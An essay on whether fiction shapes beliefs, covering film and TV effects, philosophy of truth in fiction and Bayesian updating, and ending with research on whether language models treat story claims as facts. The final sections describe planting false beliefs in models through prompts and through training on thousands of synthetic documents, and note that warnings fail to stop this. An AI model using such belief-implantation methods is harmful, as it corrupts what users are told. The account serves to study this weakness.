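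*Zero Dark Thirty* also shows torture helping to find bin Laden. *Why Hollywood's War Stories Need to Be True* (The Intercept, 2015) points out that most Americans think torture worked, as the film suggests, although a Senate investigation concluded that it did not. But a poll taken after a film's release can't show that the film caused the belief. Americans had been arguing about torture for years, and many of those polled had presumably never seen *Zero Dark Thirty*. To attribute the belief to the film, we would need to know what people thought before it came out, and whether opinion changed more among those who saw it.

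*Moving Pictures?*, an experiment by Todd Adkins and Jeremiah Castle, provides the strongest evidence that popular films can change political attitudes. They randomly assigned people to watch a film with no political message, one with subtle messages, or one with strong and explicit messages. Because assignment was random, the results can't be explained by people with certain opinions choosing certain films.

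The experiment doesn't show how much films change opinion outside the laboratory, where the average effect of entertainment seems to be smaller. The comparison between films also doesn't support The Intercept's report that they are more effective than cable news or political advertising, because it didn't include a group that watched news or advertisements instead.

### What jurors and patients expect

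*CSI* is a crime drama in which investigators solve cases with forensic science. Prosecutors complained that it made jurors expect such evidence in every trial and acquit guilty people when there was none. According to Judge Donald Shelton's *CSI Effect*, published by the National Institute of Justice, the evidence for this was largely anecdotal and came mainly from prosecutors' interviews with jurors after trials. Prosecutors who have just lost a case have a reason to prefer this explanation, and they are unlikely to interview jurors about *CSI* after they win.

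Shelton, Kim and Barak (2006), in *A Study of Juror Expectations and Demands Concerning Scientific Evidence*, surveyed 1,027 people called for jury duty in Washtenaw County, Michigan. They asked these prospective jurors what they watched on television, what scientific evidence they expected in different kinds of case, and how likely they would be to convict in various situations. They later surveyed another 1,219 people in Wayne County, which includes Detroit. They could not substantiate the prosecutors' claim in either county.

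Dayton Daily News' *Judges, lawyers split on "CSI Effect" on jurors* cites research in which 58% of jurors expected scientific evidence in every criminal case and 42% expected DNA evidence in every case. These figures don't show that *CSI* created the expectations, or that jurors will acquit when they aren't met. A juror may expect DNA evidence in a burglary trial and still convict on a convincing witness's testimony.

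Shelton and colleagues conclude that any effect of television is indirect and part of a wider change in popular and technological culture. As ABA Journal's *Law in Popular Culture* reports, Shelton favours a "tech effect", in which jurors expect more from forensic science because they see technology advancing everywhere. His evidence is that people in Wayne County who used more gadgets had higher expectations. This explanation is plausible, but people who use more gadgets may already differ from others in age, income or interest in science, a problem that also affects comparisons of viewers with non-viewers.

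The surveys are better evidence than the prosecutors' stories, though they did not test verdicts directly. People said what they would do in imagined cases, without hearing witnesses or having to persuade eleven other jurors. *CSI* could have affected an occasional trial, but there is no good evidence for the wave of wrongful acquittals that prosecutors feared.

Doctors similarly worry that patients might expect resuscitation to succeed more often than it does, because television doctors often revive people whose hearts have stopped. Holtz raises the broader possibility that dramas lead patients to demand aggressive treatment and expect good outcomes. He was discussing an analysis of popular programmes from 2004 to 2006, which found that only about 10% of health storylines showed any difficulty in getting care.

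Such an analysis can show that television presents medicine too favourably, but it can't show that viewers believe what they see. Viewers may dismiss a miraculous recovery as unrealistic. To find out, researchers would have to ask them how often real patients survive and compare their answers with those of similar people who watch other programmes. Even then, the dramas might not be the cause of any difference, because people who have spent time in hospitals might both watch fewer medical dramas and know more about survival.

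### The Martian panic

Gander and colleagues repeat the story that many listeners took Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* for news. It is probably the most famous claim about fiction's effect on an audience, so it is a useful test of how reliable such claims are.

The next day, newspapers reported panic. The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic support in his 1940 book *The Invasion from Mars*, and Freethink reports that he estimated that about a million Americans were affected. Later historians have doubted that anything like this happened.

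Snopes' *War of the Worlds* and Freethink report that a ratings company questioned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2% tuned in to the broadcast. If 2% of the country's 130 million people were listening, the audience was about 2.6 million, and almost 40% of them would have had to be affected for Cantril's figure to be right. CBS, which broadcast the play, also commissioned a survey, and its executive Frank Stanton later recalled that the people who heard the programme had taken it as a prank.

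Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, draw on research by A. Brad Schwartz and others to estimate that fewer than 50 Americans were frightened enough to run outside. They add that some of these people may have been reacting to phone calls from anxious friends rather than to the broadcast.

Some of the evidence against the panic is also weak. CBS had an interest in saying that its programme had done no harm. Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'* reports that journalists on Long Island telephoned 50 people that night and found only four listening, none of them upset. But even if a quarter of all listeners had been upset, the journalists would have had about a one in three chance of reaching four who were not. Pooley and Socolow's estimate also leaves out anyone who was terrified but stayed by the radio instead of running outside.

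It is also unclear why the story of a mass panic spread. Pooley and Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic to discredit radio, which competed with them for advertising. According to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, Schwartz doubts this explanation because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. But he agrees that the great majority of listeners knew they were hearing a play. Some people were probably fooled, but there was no mass panic.

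### Which beliefs have moved, and for how long

The best evidence is for changes in knowledge of a specific fact that few people knew beforehand. Six weeks after a *Grey's Anatomy* episode about HIV and pregnancy, viewers still knew much more about the topic than viewers had known before the episode. About half of the change in their view of mothers with HIV also remained.

Films have also changed how people imagine an unfamiliar danger. After seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*, more German viewers associated climate change with cold, and fewer were certain it would happen. A month later, the small group that researchers could reach was still less certain than before the film. Concern rose as well, but some viewers in Norwich said a month later that theirs had faded.

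Political films can shift attitudes in a controlled experiment, and *JFK* probably made its viewers more likely to believe in a conspiracy. Neither result shows a lasting change in national opinion. People also have many other sources of political information, whereas few of the *Grey's Anatomy* viewers had heard anything about the risk to a baby whose mother has HIV.

The 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* did not cause a mass panic, and surveys of more than 2,000 potential jurors did not support the claim that *CSI* leads juries to acquit. *JFK* can't have created the belief that a conspiracy killed Kennedy, because a congressional committee had endorsed it twelve years earlier. *Zero Dark Thirty* may have persuaded some viewers that torture works, but the polls people cite can't show that it did.

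## When is it reasonable to learn facts from a story?

A reader can reasonably accept a fact from a story if she has reason to think the author meant that part to match the real world and got it right, and if she isn't already more confident of a conflicting answer. Some of what readers took from stories in the experiments meets these conditions. A student who doesn't know when a political society began may reasonably accept the date in a historical novel. But if she already knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean, she shouldn't write "Atlantic" because a character said so.

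### What stories take from the real world

Authors describe only a small part of the worlds they invent and rely on readers to fill in the rest. Voltaire didn't need to say that Candide has blood in his veins. In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend explains this with what she calls the Reality Assumption, the principle that everything true of the real world is also true in a story unless the work excludes it.

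The debate she joined owes much to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed a test for what is true in a story in *Truth in fiction* (1978). We imagine the possible worlds in which someone tells the same story as known fact, and pick out those most like our own. Whatever is true in them is true in the story. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, gives the example that Sherlock Holmes has a longer walk from Baker Street to Waterloo station than to Paddington. Conan Doyle didn't have to say so, because the real Baker Street is closer to Paddington.

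Lewis also offered a second version, which picks out the worlds most like the one the author's community openly believed in. Suppose people who think the earth is flat tell a story that ends with a ship sailing over the horizon. The ship sails safely on under the first version, which takes the real world as background, but it may fall off the edge under the second, which uses the community's beliefs. So under the second version, a reader who works out what is true in an old story may learn only what people used to believe.

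Friend thinks the real world is the better starting point. A reader who wants to fill a gap in *Wolf Hall*, Hilary Mantel's novel about Thomas Cromwell at the court of Henry VIII, should find out what happened, not what most people think happened. But Friend also rejects Lewis's first version as a general rule. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, mice built the earth as a computer. If that were true, much else might be different too, perhaps including human psychology, yet readers easily understand the hero's reactions. Friend concludes that readers start by assuming everything that is true in reality and drop only what the story contradicts.

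Readers do seem to assume much of this background. Friend cites an experiment by Weisberg and Goodstein (2009), who gave people three short stories, ranging from realistic to very unrealistic, and asked whether various real facts that were irrelevant to the plots also held in the stories. For the realistic story, people accepted about three-quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the two less realistic stories, they accepted the mathematical facts just as often but only about half of the scientific ones. They were less willing to assume facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as that Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States.

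These results support a weaker claim than Friend's. On her view, all the facts held in the realistic story if nothing in it excluded them, but people rejected about a quarter of even the mathematical ones. They seem to have assumed that real-world facts probably, but not certainly, hold in a story. They were most doubtful about facts that could have been otherwise, such as the Pacific being larger than the Atlantic, which are the kind that the quiz experiments test.

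### From the story back to the world

Someone who learns from a story reasons in the opposite direction, from the story to the world. The Reality Assumption helps her less than it seems to, because it covers details the author leaves out, while leakage usually comes from explicit statements. Such statements are also the most familiar way for a story to depart from reality, so a reader can't infer that a sentence is true merely because the rest of the story's world resembles ours.

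Still, authors usually have a reason for what they change. Chinua Achebe needed a village for *Things Fall Apart* and invented one, but he placed it near a real Nigerian city. If a novel includes a remark about oceans that doesn't matter to the plot, the author probably didn't alter the facts on purpose, but also had little reason to check them.

Authors make mistakes even about facts that matter to the plot. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) describes Lewis's example from the Sherlock Holmes story "The Speckled Band". Holmes concludes that a viper reached its victim by climbing a rope, which a real Russell's viper can't do. Lewis notes that the story never quite establishes that Holmes was right, so Holmes may have bungled the case. More likely, Conan Doyle knew little about snakes, and a reader who trusted him would have learned something false.

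Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, explains how readers could be justified in inferring facts about the world from a story. An author and her readers may share an understanding that the story will not depart from what she believes is true, at least on general questions. Readers who know that she is well informed can then learn about the world by working out what is true in the story. Lewis adds that the inference fails if she is mistaken or uses this understanding to deceive them.

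A reader needs to know something about both the author's competence and the conventions of the genre. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *Bring Up the Bodies*, Mantel's sequel to *Wolf Hall*. A reader can reasonably learn from the novel that Anne Boleyn was executed after a trial for treason, because historical novelists normally keep to the major known events. The reader has much less reason to conclude that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel makes her, because the records don't settle what she was like and historical novelists claim the right to speculate about motives.

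General rules about a genre can also make a reader too cautious. Friend (2006), in *Narrating the Truth (More or Less)*, discusses Gore Vidal's novel *Lincoln*, which mentions that the president took a laxative called Blue Mass. This is true, but many readers might reject it because they know that historical novelists invent small details. Vidal employed a researcher to correct his errors, consulted a leading Lincoln scholar, and listed his inventions in an afterword. Friend concludes that "I read it in a novel" is generally a poor reason for a belief about history, while "I read it in Gore Vidal's novel *Lincoln*" is a good one. She assumes for the sake of argument that Vidal is accurate, and a reader would have to do some research to confirm it.

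An afterword is an unusually clear sign of which parts an author means as information. Some passages are themselves informative, such as the parts of *Notre Dame de Paris* that, according to Currie and colleagues, Victor Hugo wrote to inform readers about the cathedral's history and condition. In Vidal's *Lincoln*, by contrast, it is the president's secretary who thinks that Ulysses Grant had failed in the saddlery business. A historian objected that Grant had only been an employee, but Vidal thought he was treating a character's idle remark as the author's assertion.

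Events in a plot are harder to interpret than statements. In *Papers on learning from fiction*, Currie summarises an argument he made with Jerrold Levinson in 2017. They argued that a reader who learns about causes from a story assumes that one thing really causes another in the story, that the author based this connection on what she believed to be fact, and that she was right. They warn that even the first assumption may be false, because an event may happen only because the author wanted it to.

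In an episode of *Boston Legal*, a child dies despite an EpiPen. The writers could have included this because a legal drama needs a disputed death, whatever they believed about EpiPens. A viewer who infers that they thought EpiPens were unreliable may therefore be mistaken.

### Is a novelist a witness?

People learn most facts by believing testimony, the philosophers' term for what others tell us. If novelists give testimony about the real world, a reader may be entitled to trust them much as she trusts a friend or a newspaper. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti discuss this as an objection to their argument, since readers who rely on an author's testimony are trying to believe what is true.

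In *Fiction as a defeater*, Stokke (2025) argues that learning from a novel is never like learning from ordinary testimony. His example is a sentence in A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book*, which states that the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, branched out of the Fellowship of the New Life in 1884. The sentence is true, and Byatt took the date from historical evidence. But a reader with no other evidence is not justified in believing it, because novelists make so many things up.

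Stokke calls the fact that the book is fiction an "undercutting defeater". It removes the support that the sentence would otherwise have given for the date, without giving the reader any reason to think the date is wrong. She can restore that support with other evidence, for instance if she knows that the book is a historical novel and that the Fabian Society existed. Hearing something from a friend does not undermine her belief in the same way, even though friends are sometimes wrong.

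In practice the difference may be small. Most sentences in a novel are about invented people, but most background remarks about real geography or history are probably true. A reader with some experience of realistic novels knows this, so she nearly always has some of the further evidence that Stokke requires. His argument is stronger when a reader doesn't know what kind of book she is reading. As Stokke points out, there are novels in which Abraham Lincoln hunts vampires, so someone who knows only that a book is about Lincoln should not believe what it says about his parents.

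A reader can also rely on an author who isn't telling her anything. Currie and colleagues compare this to seeing someone take an umbrella and concluding that it is raining. That person hasn't said so, but the conclusion is sensible if she is likely to know. Mantel, similarly, may not have been telling her readers about Boleyn's execution, because she may have assumed they already knew.

Anna Ichino and Currie (2017) are more pessimistic. They argue that inferring an author's beliefs from a story is risky, especially on questions of value, which the reader has little hope of checking independently. They add that trust can make other communication more reliable but can't help readers of fiction much. One likely reason is that a novelist hasn't promised to get the streets right, whereas a friend who gives directions knows that the listener will act on them and complain if they are wrong.

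In *Learning from Fiction?*, Boyd replies that Currie sets the wrong standard. He argues that science also depends on imagination, and that later discoveries often overturn what scientists thought secure. This is a reasonable defence of fiction as a source of new ideas, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which ocean is largest, because she needs a source that usually gets such facts right.

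The reader has to be reliable too. Friend argues that someone who would believe the science-fiction writer Jules Verne as readily as Vidal doesn't gain knowledge from Vidal, because such a reader is right only by luck. *Believing in Stories* (Friend 2014) discusses experiments suggesting that, for some information, readers are at least as likely to believe fiction as non-fiction. Because these findings suggest that readers are not careful enough, Friend thinks they cast more doubt on learning from fiction than the usual philosophical objections do. She responds by appealing to the competences people use when they read fiction.

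Readers have such competences, but unevenly. They take less information from fantastical stories than from realistic ones, and less from narrators with bad memories, so they do respond to signs of unreliability. They are much worse at noticing when a plausible sentence contradicts something they know. Friend's answer is therefore more convincing when readers are judging what kind of book they have than when they need to notice a single false claim, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

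### How far one remark should move a reader

How far a remark should change a reader's mind depends on how sure she was beforehand and on how well such remarks track the truth. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of coming across the remark if one answer is right, divided by the probability of coming across it if the other is right.

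Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the Pacific is the largest ocean and thinks that the only other possibility is the Atlantic. Her odds for the Pacific are 99 to 1. A character in a realistic novel then calls the Atlantic the largest ocean. Suppose that such remarks favour the truth nine to one, so that she would be nine times as likely to meet this one if it were true as if it were false. The likelihood ratio for the Pacific is then 1/9:

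99/1 × 1/9 = 11/1

She should now be about 92% sure that the answer is the Pacific. The remark has given her some reason for doubt, but she should still answer "Pacific".

To check this, suppose she is 99% sure of each of 1,000 answers like this one, and 990 of them are correct. If novelists get such facts right nine times in ten, they will contradict her on 99 of the 990 correct answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. So when a novelist contradicts her, she is right 99 times out of 108.

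Now suppose she reads Byatt's sentence about the Fabian Society, having thought 1884 and 1885 equally likely. Her odds for 1884 rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so she should be 90% sure of it. If she had read either remark in a fantasy whose author freely rearranges geography and history, the remark might be just as likely to appear whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and her odds should not change.

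| Remark | Setting | Odds before | Odds after | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic is the largest ocean | Realistic | 99 to 1 for the Pacific | 11 to 1 for the Pacific | Pacific |
| The Fabian Society began in 1884 | Realistic | Even | 9 to 1 for 1884 | 1884 |
| The Atlantic is the largest ocean | Fantasy | 99 to 1 for the Pacific | 99 to 1 for the Pacific | Pacific |
| The Fabian Society began in 1884 | Fantasy | Even | Even | Don't know |

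With remarks of this strength, a reader should change her answer only if she was less than 90% sure of it. A remark would have to favour the truth by more than 99 to 1 to overturn an answer she was 99% sure of, and she can expect that reliability from an encyclopedia but not from a sailor in a short story.

A character's remark can even be evidence that the remark is false. If an author wants to show that a character is ignorant, she will have him say something false. Suppose that a remark by a known fool is nine times as likely to appear in a story if it is false as if it is true. If a reader starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Pacific is the largest ocean, and the fool says it is the Atlantic, the reader's odds for the Pacific should rise to 891 to 1.

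The nine-to-one figure is only an assumption, and readers should adjust it as they go. A reader who notices that a novelist has put the Great Red Spot on Saturn has learned that this novelist is careless about astronomy, and should give less weight to her next remark about a planet.

### Which leakage a careful reader could defend

Leakage covers both the reader who accepts 1884 and the one who switches to "Atlantic", but only the first could defend her answer. She could defend it even if Byatt had got the date wrong, because a reasonable belief can be false.

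The quiz experiments contain both kinds. Among the 72 students who read two stories each, most of the wrong answers picked up from the stories replaced a blank or a different mistake. Many of the students who gave these answers probably had no firm opinion, so they could have reasoned like the reader of Byatt. The rest replaced correct answers, which is harder to excuse unless the students had been unsure of the correct answers. This division is rough because nobody measured how sure the students were.

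The participants in *Creating illusions of knowledge* who contradicted the correct answers they had been most confident about made clearer errors. Even if they had been only 95% sure of those answers, a remark that favored the wrong answer by nine to one should have left them with odds of about 2 to 1 for the right answer.

The students who ignored warnings are also hard to defend. Without a warning, a reader may assume that an ordinary short story gets most of its facts right. Once she is told that the stories contain errors, she should give each remark less weight, even about facts she doesn't know. If a study uses as many false remarks as correct ones, they deserve no weight at all. She couldn't know the exact proportion, but if she was careful, she should have become at least somewhat less willing to repeat what she had read.

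Changes in opinion are easier to justify, at least when they are small. The reader who goes from 99% to 92% sure of the Pacific has become less confident without changing sides, much like someone who agrees slightly less that exercise is good for the heart after a character disputes it. If the character might know something about hearts, a slight shift is reasonable. Appel and Richter reported that the shift grew over the next two weeks. That growth would be reasonable only if the reader had met new evidence in the meantime, because forgetting that a claim came from a story is not evidence for it.

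A defensible answer may still come from careless thinking. A student might write "1884" after considering what kind of novel she had read, or because it was the first date that came to mind. A researcher could tell these apart by giving people the same obscure claim in stories of varying reliability and checking whether their confidence changed by about the right amount. Existing experiments with settings and narrators show changes in the right direction, but didn't ask readers how reliable they thought each remark was, so we can't say whether the changes were large enough.

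How sure a reader needs to be also depends on what she will do with the claim. A 90% chance of being right is enough for a pub quiz, but not for a parent who has learned from a television drama how to treat an allergic reaction and could check with a doctor or read the instructions.

### Why the source still matters

It might seem that a reader who has adjusted her confidence correctly can forget where the claim came from. But she still needs to know the source to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she becomes 92% sure of the Pacific after reading the novel and then forgets the book. A month later she has a vague memory that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. If she takes this for a new piece of evidence as strong as the original remark, her odds change again, and a third time if the memory comes back:

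| Times she counts the remark | Odds, Pacific to Atlantic | Confidence in the Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 11 to 9 | 55% |
| 3 | 11 to 81 | 12% |

She now believes that the Atlantic is larger, although she has read only one remark and her first adjustment was reasonable. The same thing can happen if she rereads the novel or hears the claim from a friend who got it from the same book. Repetition tends to make a claim seem truer even though the author is no better informed.

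She also needs to remember the source so that she can correct a mistake. If she learns that the novelist moved several dates to suit the plot, she should go back to thinking that 1884 and 1885 are equally likely. She can do this only if she remembers that the novel was her reason for preferring 1884. If she comes to think she knew the date all along, as readers often do, she has no reason to reconsider it when she hears that the novel was inaccurate.

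Lewis describes a way of learning from fiction that depends less on the author. A story may draw a reader's attention to an idea she has never put into words but already has plenty of evidence for. Once she considers it, she can see that it is true, and her evidence still supports it even if she forgets the book. But Lewis warns that people also store up misleading evidence, so some falsehoods "need only be stated to be believed". The remark about the Atlantic may be one of them for a reader who remembers how vast that ocean looks on a map. If she remembers that the idea came from a line in a novel, she at least knows that neither the line nor her impression of the map is a measurement.

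Other people also depend on her remembering the source. If she tells a friend that she read the date in a novel, he can decide how much to trust it. But if she only says that the Fabian Society began in 1884, he will probably assume that she knows, and may trust her statement more than she should have trusted the novel.

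## Do language models treat claims in stories as facts?

Language models often use claims from fiction as facts, even when they can identify the source as fiction. A model with a story in its prompt tends to answer from the story, though it may retract a claim from the story when challenged. Training a model on false documents has a deeper effect, and warnings in those documents do little to prevent it. Models don't treat everything in fiction as fact, however, and correctly describe Hogwarts as an invented school.

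### Two ways a text can affect a model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on huge amounts of text.

Someone can put a text in the prompt, the material a model works from when it answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the text has no effect on other conversations. A developer can also train the model on the text, which adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. This training affects later conversations even though the text is not in the prompt.

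Suppose a user pastes in a story that calls the Atlantic the largest ocean, then asks which ocean is largest. A model that answers "the Atlantic" may only be reporting what the story says. But if a developer trained the model on the story, and it gives the same answer with no story in the prompt, it is making a false statement about the world. We therefore can't infer the effects of training on a story from tests that put the story in the prompt, or vice versa.

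### How researchers measure belief in a model

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model, or a student, has a settled belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested planted claims in several ways, much as one might test a person's beliefs. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

Some tests check whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. For example, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In other tests, they challenged the model by telling it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim.

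Researchers also looked inside the model using a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that they fit to the model's internal activity while it processes statements they know to be true or false. They can then check whether the activity for a planted claim is more like that for the true statements or the false ones. This evidence is indirect, because a probe may respond to a quirk of the planted documents, such as unusual wording.

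Different tests of whether a model treats a claim as fact can give different results. One model was trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It then used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, an inconsistency that a quiz alone would not have shown.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count a response as belief only if the model acts on a claim in the prompt without naming the prompt as its source. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true, and the word has the same meaning here.

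### Stories in the prompt

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction, each labelled with a web address. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. In one story, a mother recalls reading that a federal disability agency has a budget of $9.5 billion, while an encyclopedia-style article puts the agency's budget at $11 billion.

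In one task, the story was the only document that answered the question, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In another, an encyclopedia article contradicted the story. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from an article and a story that contained different information. The table shows how often four of the models failed with fan fiction.

| Model | Answered when the story was the only source | Failed to give the encyclopedia's answer | Used the story in a summary |
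|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The agencies were invented, so a model could hardly have produced the story's figures without the story. The rate in a neutral condition would therefore be close to zero, which means nearly all of the first column is leakage in the sense of use.

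It is less clear that the models accepted the figures as true. When the story was the only source, o3 almost always answered from it, but when it also had an encyclopedia, it nearly always used that instead. So o3 must have distinguished between the sources. With only a story available, it may have treated the question as a request to find the answer in the documents, although the instructions said otherwise.

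The summaries are harder to excuse, because the models had a reliable article and could have left the story out. Every model in the test included some untrustworthy material in its summaries. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source, but then named a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

A fiction label also seems to have discouraged the model from using a source less than a ranting tone did. When the only source was an anonymous, conspiratorial document, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered from it 46.7% of the time, compared with 71.3% for fan fiction. The story about the agency may have seemed more believable because it was calm and realistic, like the stories that mislead people.

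Style also affected the results of a much larger test. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models false passages in six styles, including news reports, blogs and technical language. Formal, objective passages misled models more on questions that depended on a single fact, while narrative, subjective passages misled them more on questions that required combining several facts. None of the six styles was fiction, so these results don't show whether a model discounts claims made in a story.

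Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests. Some work from 2026 examines how models handle suppositions and invented material, but it mostly measures things other than belief.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem that mentions 14 items but no price. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42. When it began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it couldn't work out the total. The model evidently detected when a price was missing, but it used an invented one without comment.

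Most people would also answer $42, because people normally take "given that" to mean they should reason from whatever follows. The answer is leakage only if the model then treats the $3 as a fact about Jones. Another error in the same work is closer to leakage. Models sometimes wrote that a passage stated a figure that had appeared only in the question, and so presented a supposition as something a source had reported.

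In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote up factual, fictional and counterfactual versions of 912 sets of data. On a scale from 1 to 5, their texts scored 4.49, 4.46 and 4.44 respectively for faithfulness to the data. Models can evidently report fiction almost as accurately as fact, but this does not show that they treat fiction as fact, since a good summary of a novel is also faithful to the novel.

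The experiments by Sutradhar and Roger are more informative because they record whether a model cites the source of a claim. They put false statements in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and asked questions about them. In one set of 80 statements, the model went along with the falsehood in 30% of its responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. In another test, the model maintained the false claim in fewer than 1% of conversations after the user twice told it that it was wrong.

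So this model mostly kept the claims tied to their source, which resembles compartmentalisation in readers. But the claims were not stories, and Sutradhar and Roger note that models act on false facts more when those facts are written in a narrative style. Further training can also stop a model from citing the prompt. After training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, the model acted on new ones without citing the prompt in 86% of responses to simple questions, up from 9%.

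Slocum and colleagues found a similar weakness in prompted beliefs with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their persuasive prompts got it to use false claims in practical tasks, but it often abandoned those claims under pressure. When they told it to pretend that a claim was true, it also answered ordinary questions as if it were, but was much worse at keeping this up when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning.

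The evidence from inside the models is mixed. Standard probes classified most falsehoods given to Llama in prompts as true, although stricter probes could usually distinguish them from real knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, a different technique detected words such as "false" and "wrong" when the prompt contained a false claim, but almost never when it contained a true one. Probes might partly reflect what is accepted as true in the current conversation, so a model playing along with a story could look as if it believes the story.

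### Training on documents that say they are false

To plant a claim through training, Slocum and colleagues had another model write roughly 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. They mixed these with ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture. The resulting beliefs were much harder to dislodge than those created by prompting, except when a claim contradicted basic knowledge, as the one about gravity did.

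They then added a warning to the top of every document, saying that someone had planted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to the more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Even calling a document a fake from "Makebelievistan" did not weaken belief in the plausible claims.

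The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily recognised them as false, but it did not use that ability during training. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous or invented ones made no difference either.

An instruction to pretend worked better. In this version, each training example was a conversation that opened with an instruction listing the false claims, labeling them false, and telling the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction before testing, the model no longer showed the false beliefs. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in the egregious claims but only partly prevented belief in the others.

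Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its normal answers. Another possibility is that the conversations barely changed the weights. Training changes the weights only to the extent that the model fails to predict the text, and a model that follows instructions would already give the false answers when told to. But the longer warnings also summarised the false claims in advance, which should have made the documents easier to predict, and they didn't stop the model from treating the claims as facts.

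The results with documents matter more for fiction, because a novel in a model's training data is a document that is at best labeled as fiction, not a conversation in which someone has told the model to pretend.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested notes that explicitly called the material imaginary. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded notes before and after each document said that none of this had happened. Penman reports that models interpret such notes correctly in a prompt, but that the notes have little effect when models are trained on them. Mayne and colleagues named this "Negation Neglect".

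The table shows how often Qwen3-8B treated the planted material as false after training. The last column gives results for Goggles, Penman's proposed remedy, with no notes in the documents.

| Planted material | No notes | Notes saying it is untrue | Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
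| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The notes gave no clear protection. The apparent harm in the dentist case is probably not meaningful, since the 30% figure has a margin of error of 20 points.

But the figures for invented people may exaggerate how much the model believed. Penman counted a model as having absorbed the claim if it supplied further details, such as made-up opening hours for the dentist. A model could do this without treating the dentist as real, just as a person can say Harry Potter belongs to Gryffindor without thinking he exists. The Sheeran claim is a better test because it concerns a real person and a real race, and the notes made no difference there either.

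Goggles is a small network, used only during training, that alters how each document adjusts the model's weights. Penman trained it to produce adjustments that would make the model answer like a copy that had the documents in its prompt, along with a statement that they were fictional. The method therefore uses the model's ability to take account of such a statement in a prompt to correct its failure to do so in training. Goggles also worked on documents it had not been trained on.

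Penman tested the method only on this one small model, and only with limited changes to its weights. Someone must also decide which documents to apply the method to, which may be harder for novels than for these documents because novels also contain true information. In Penman's tests, the model kept its existing knowledge of related real facts. But he did not test whether it could learn a new true fact from a document while treating the rest as fiction, as a reader does with a good historical novel.

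### Why models can tell that Hogwarts is invented

If labels have so little effect in training, it may seem strange that models don't treat Sherlock Holmes as a real detective. Their training data presumably contain many stories and discussions about him.

Sutradhar and Roger measured this by asking whether various things were "real or fictional" and recording the probability that the model assigned to each word:

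confidence that it is real = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger applied the same kind of measure to Qwen3-8B and to 25 copies they had trained, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact.

| Names | Original model | After training on a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction, such as Hogwarts | 0.2% | 6.3% |
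| Newly invented, such as the mineral "orrenite" | 0.8% | 34.3% |
| Real things similar to the invented ones | 94.6% | 96.3% |

The original model almost always recognised famous fiction as fictional. It also rejected names that the researchers had just made up. It can't have known these were fictional, so it probably rejected them because they were unfamiliar and the question offered "fictional" as an answer. Training the model on documents that confidently stated one falsehood made it much more likely to accept other invented names as real, while its judgement of famous fiction changed much less.

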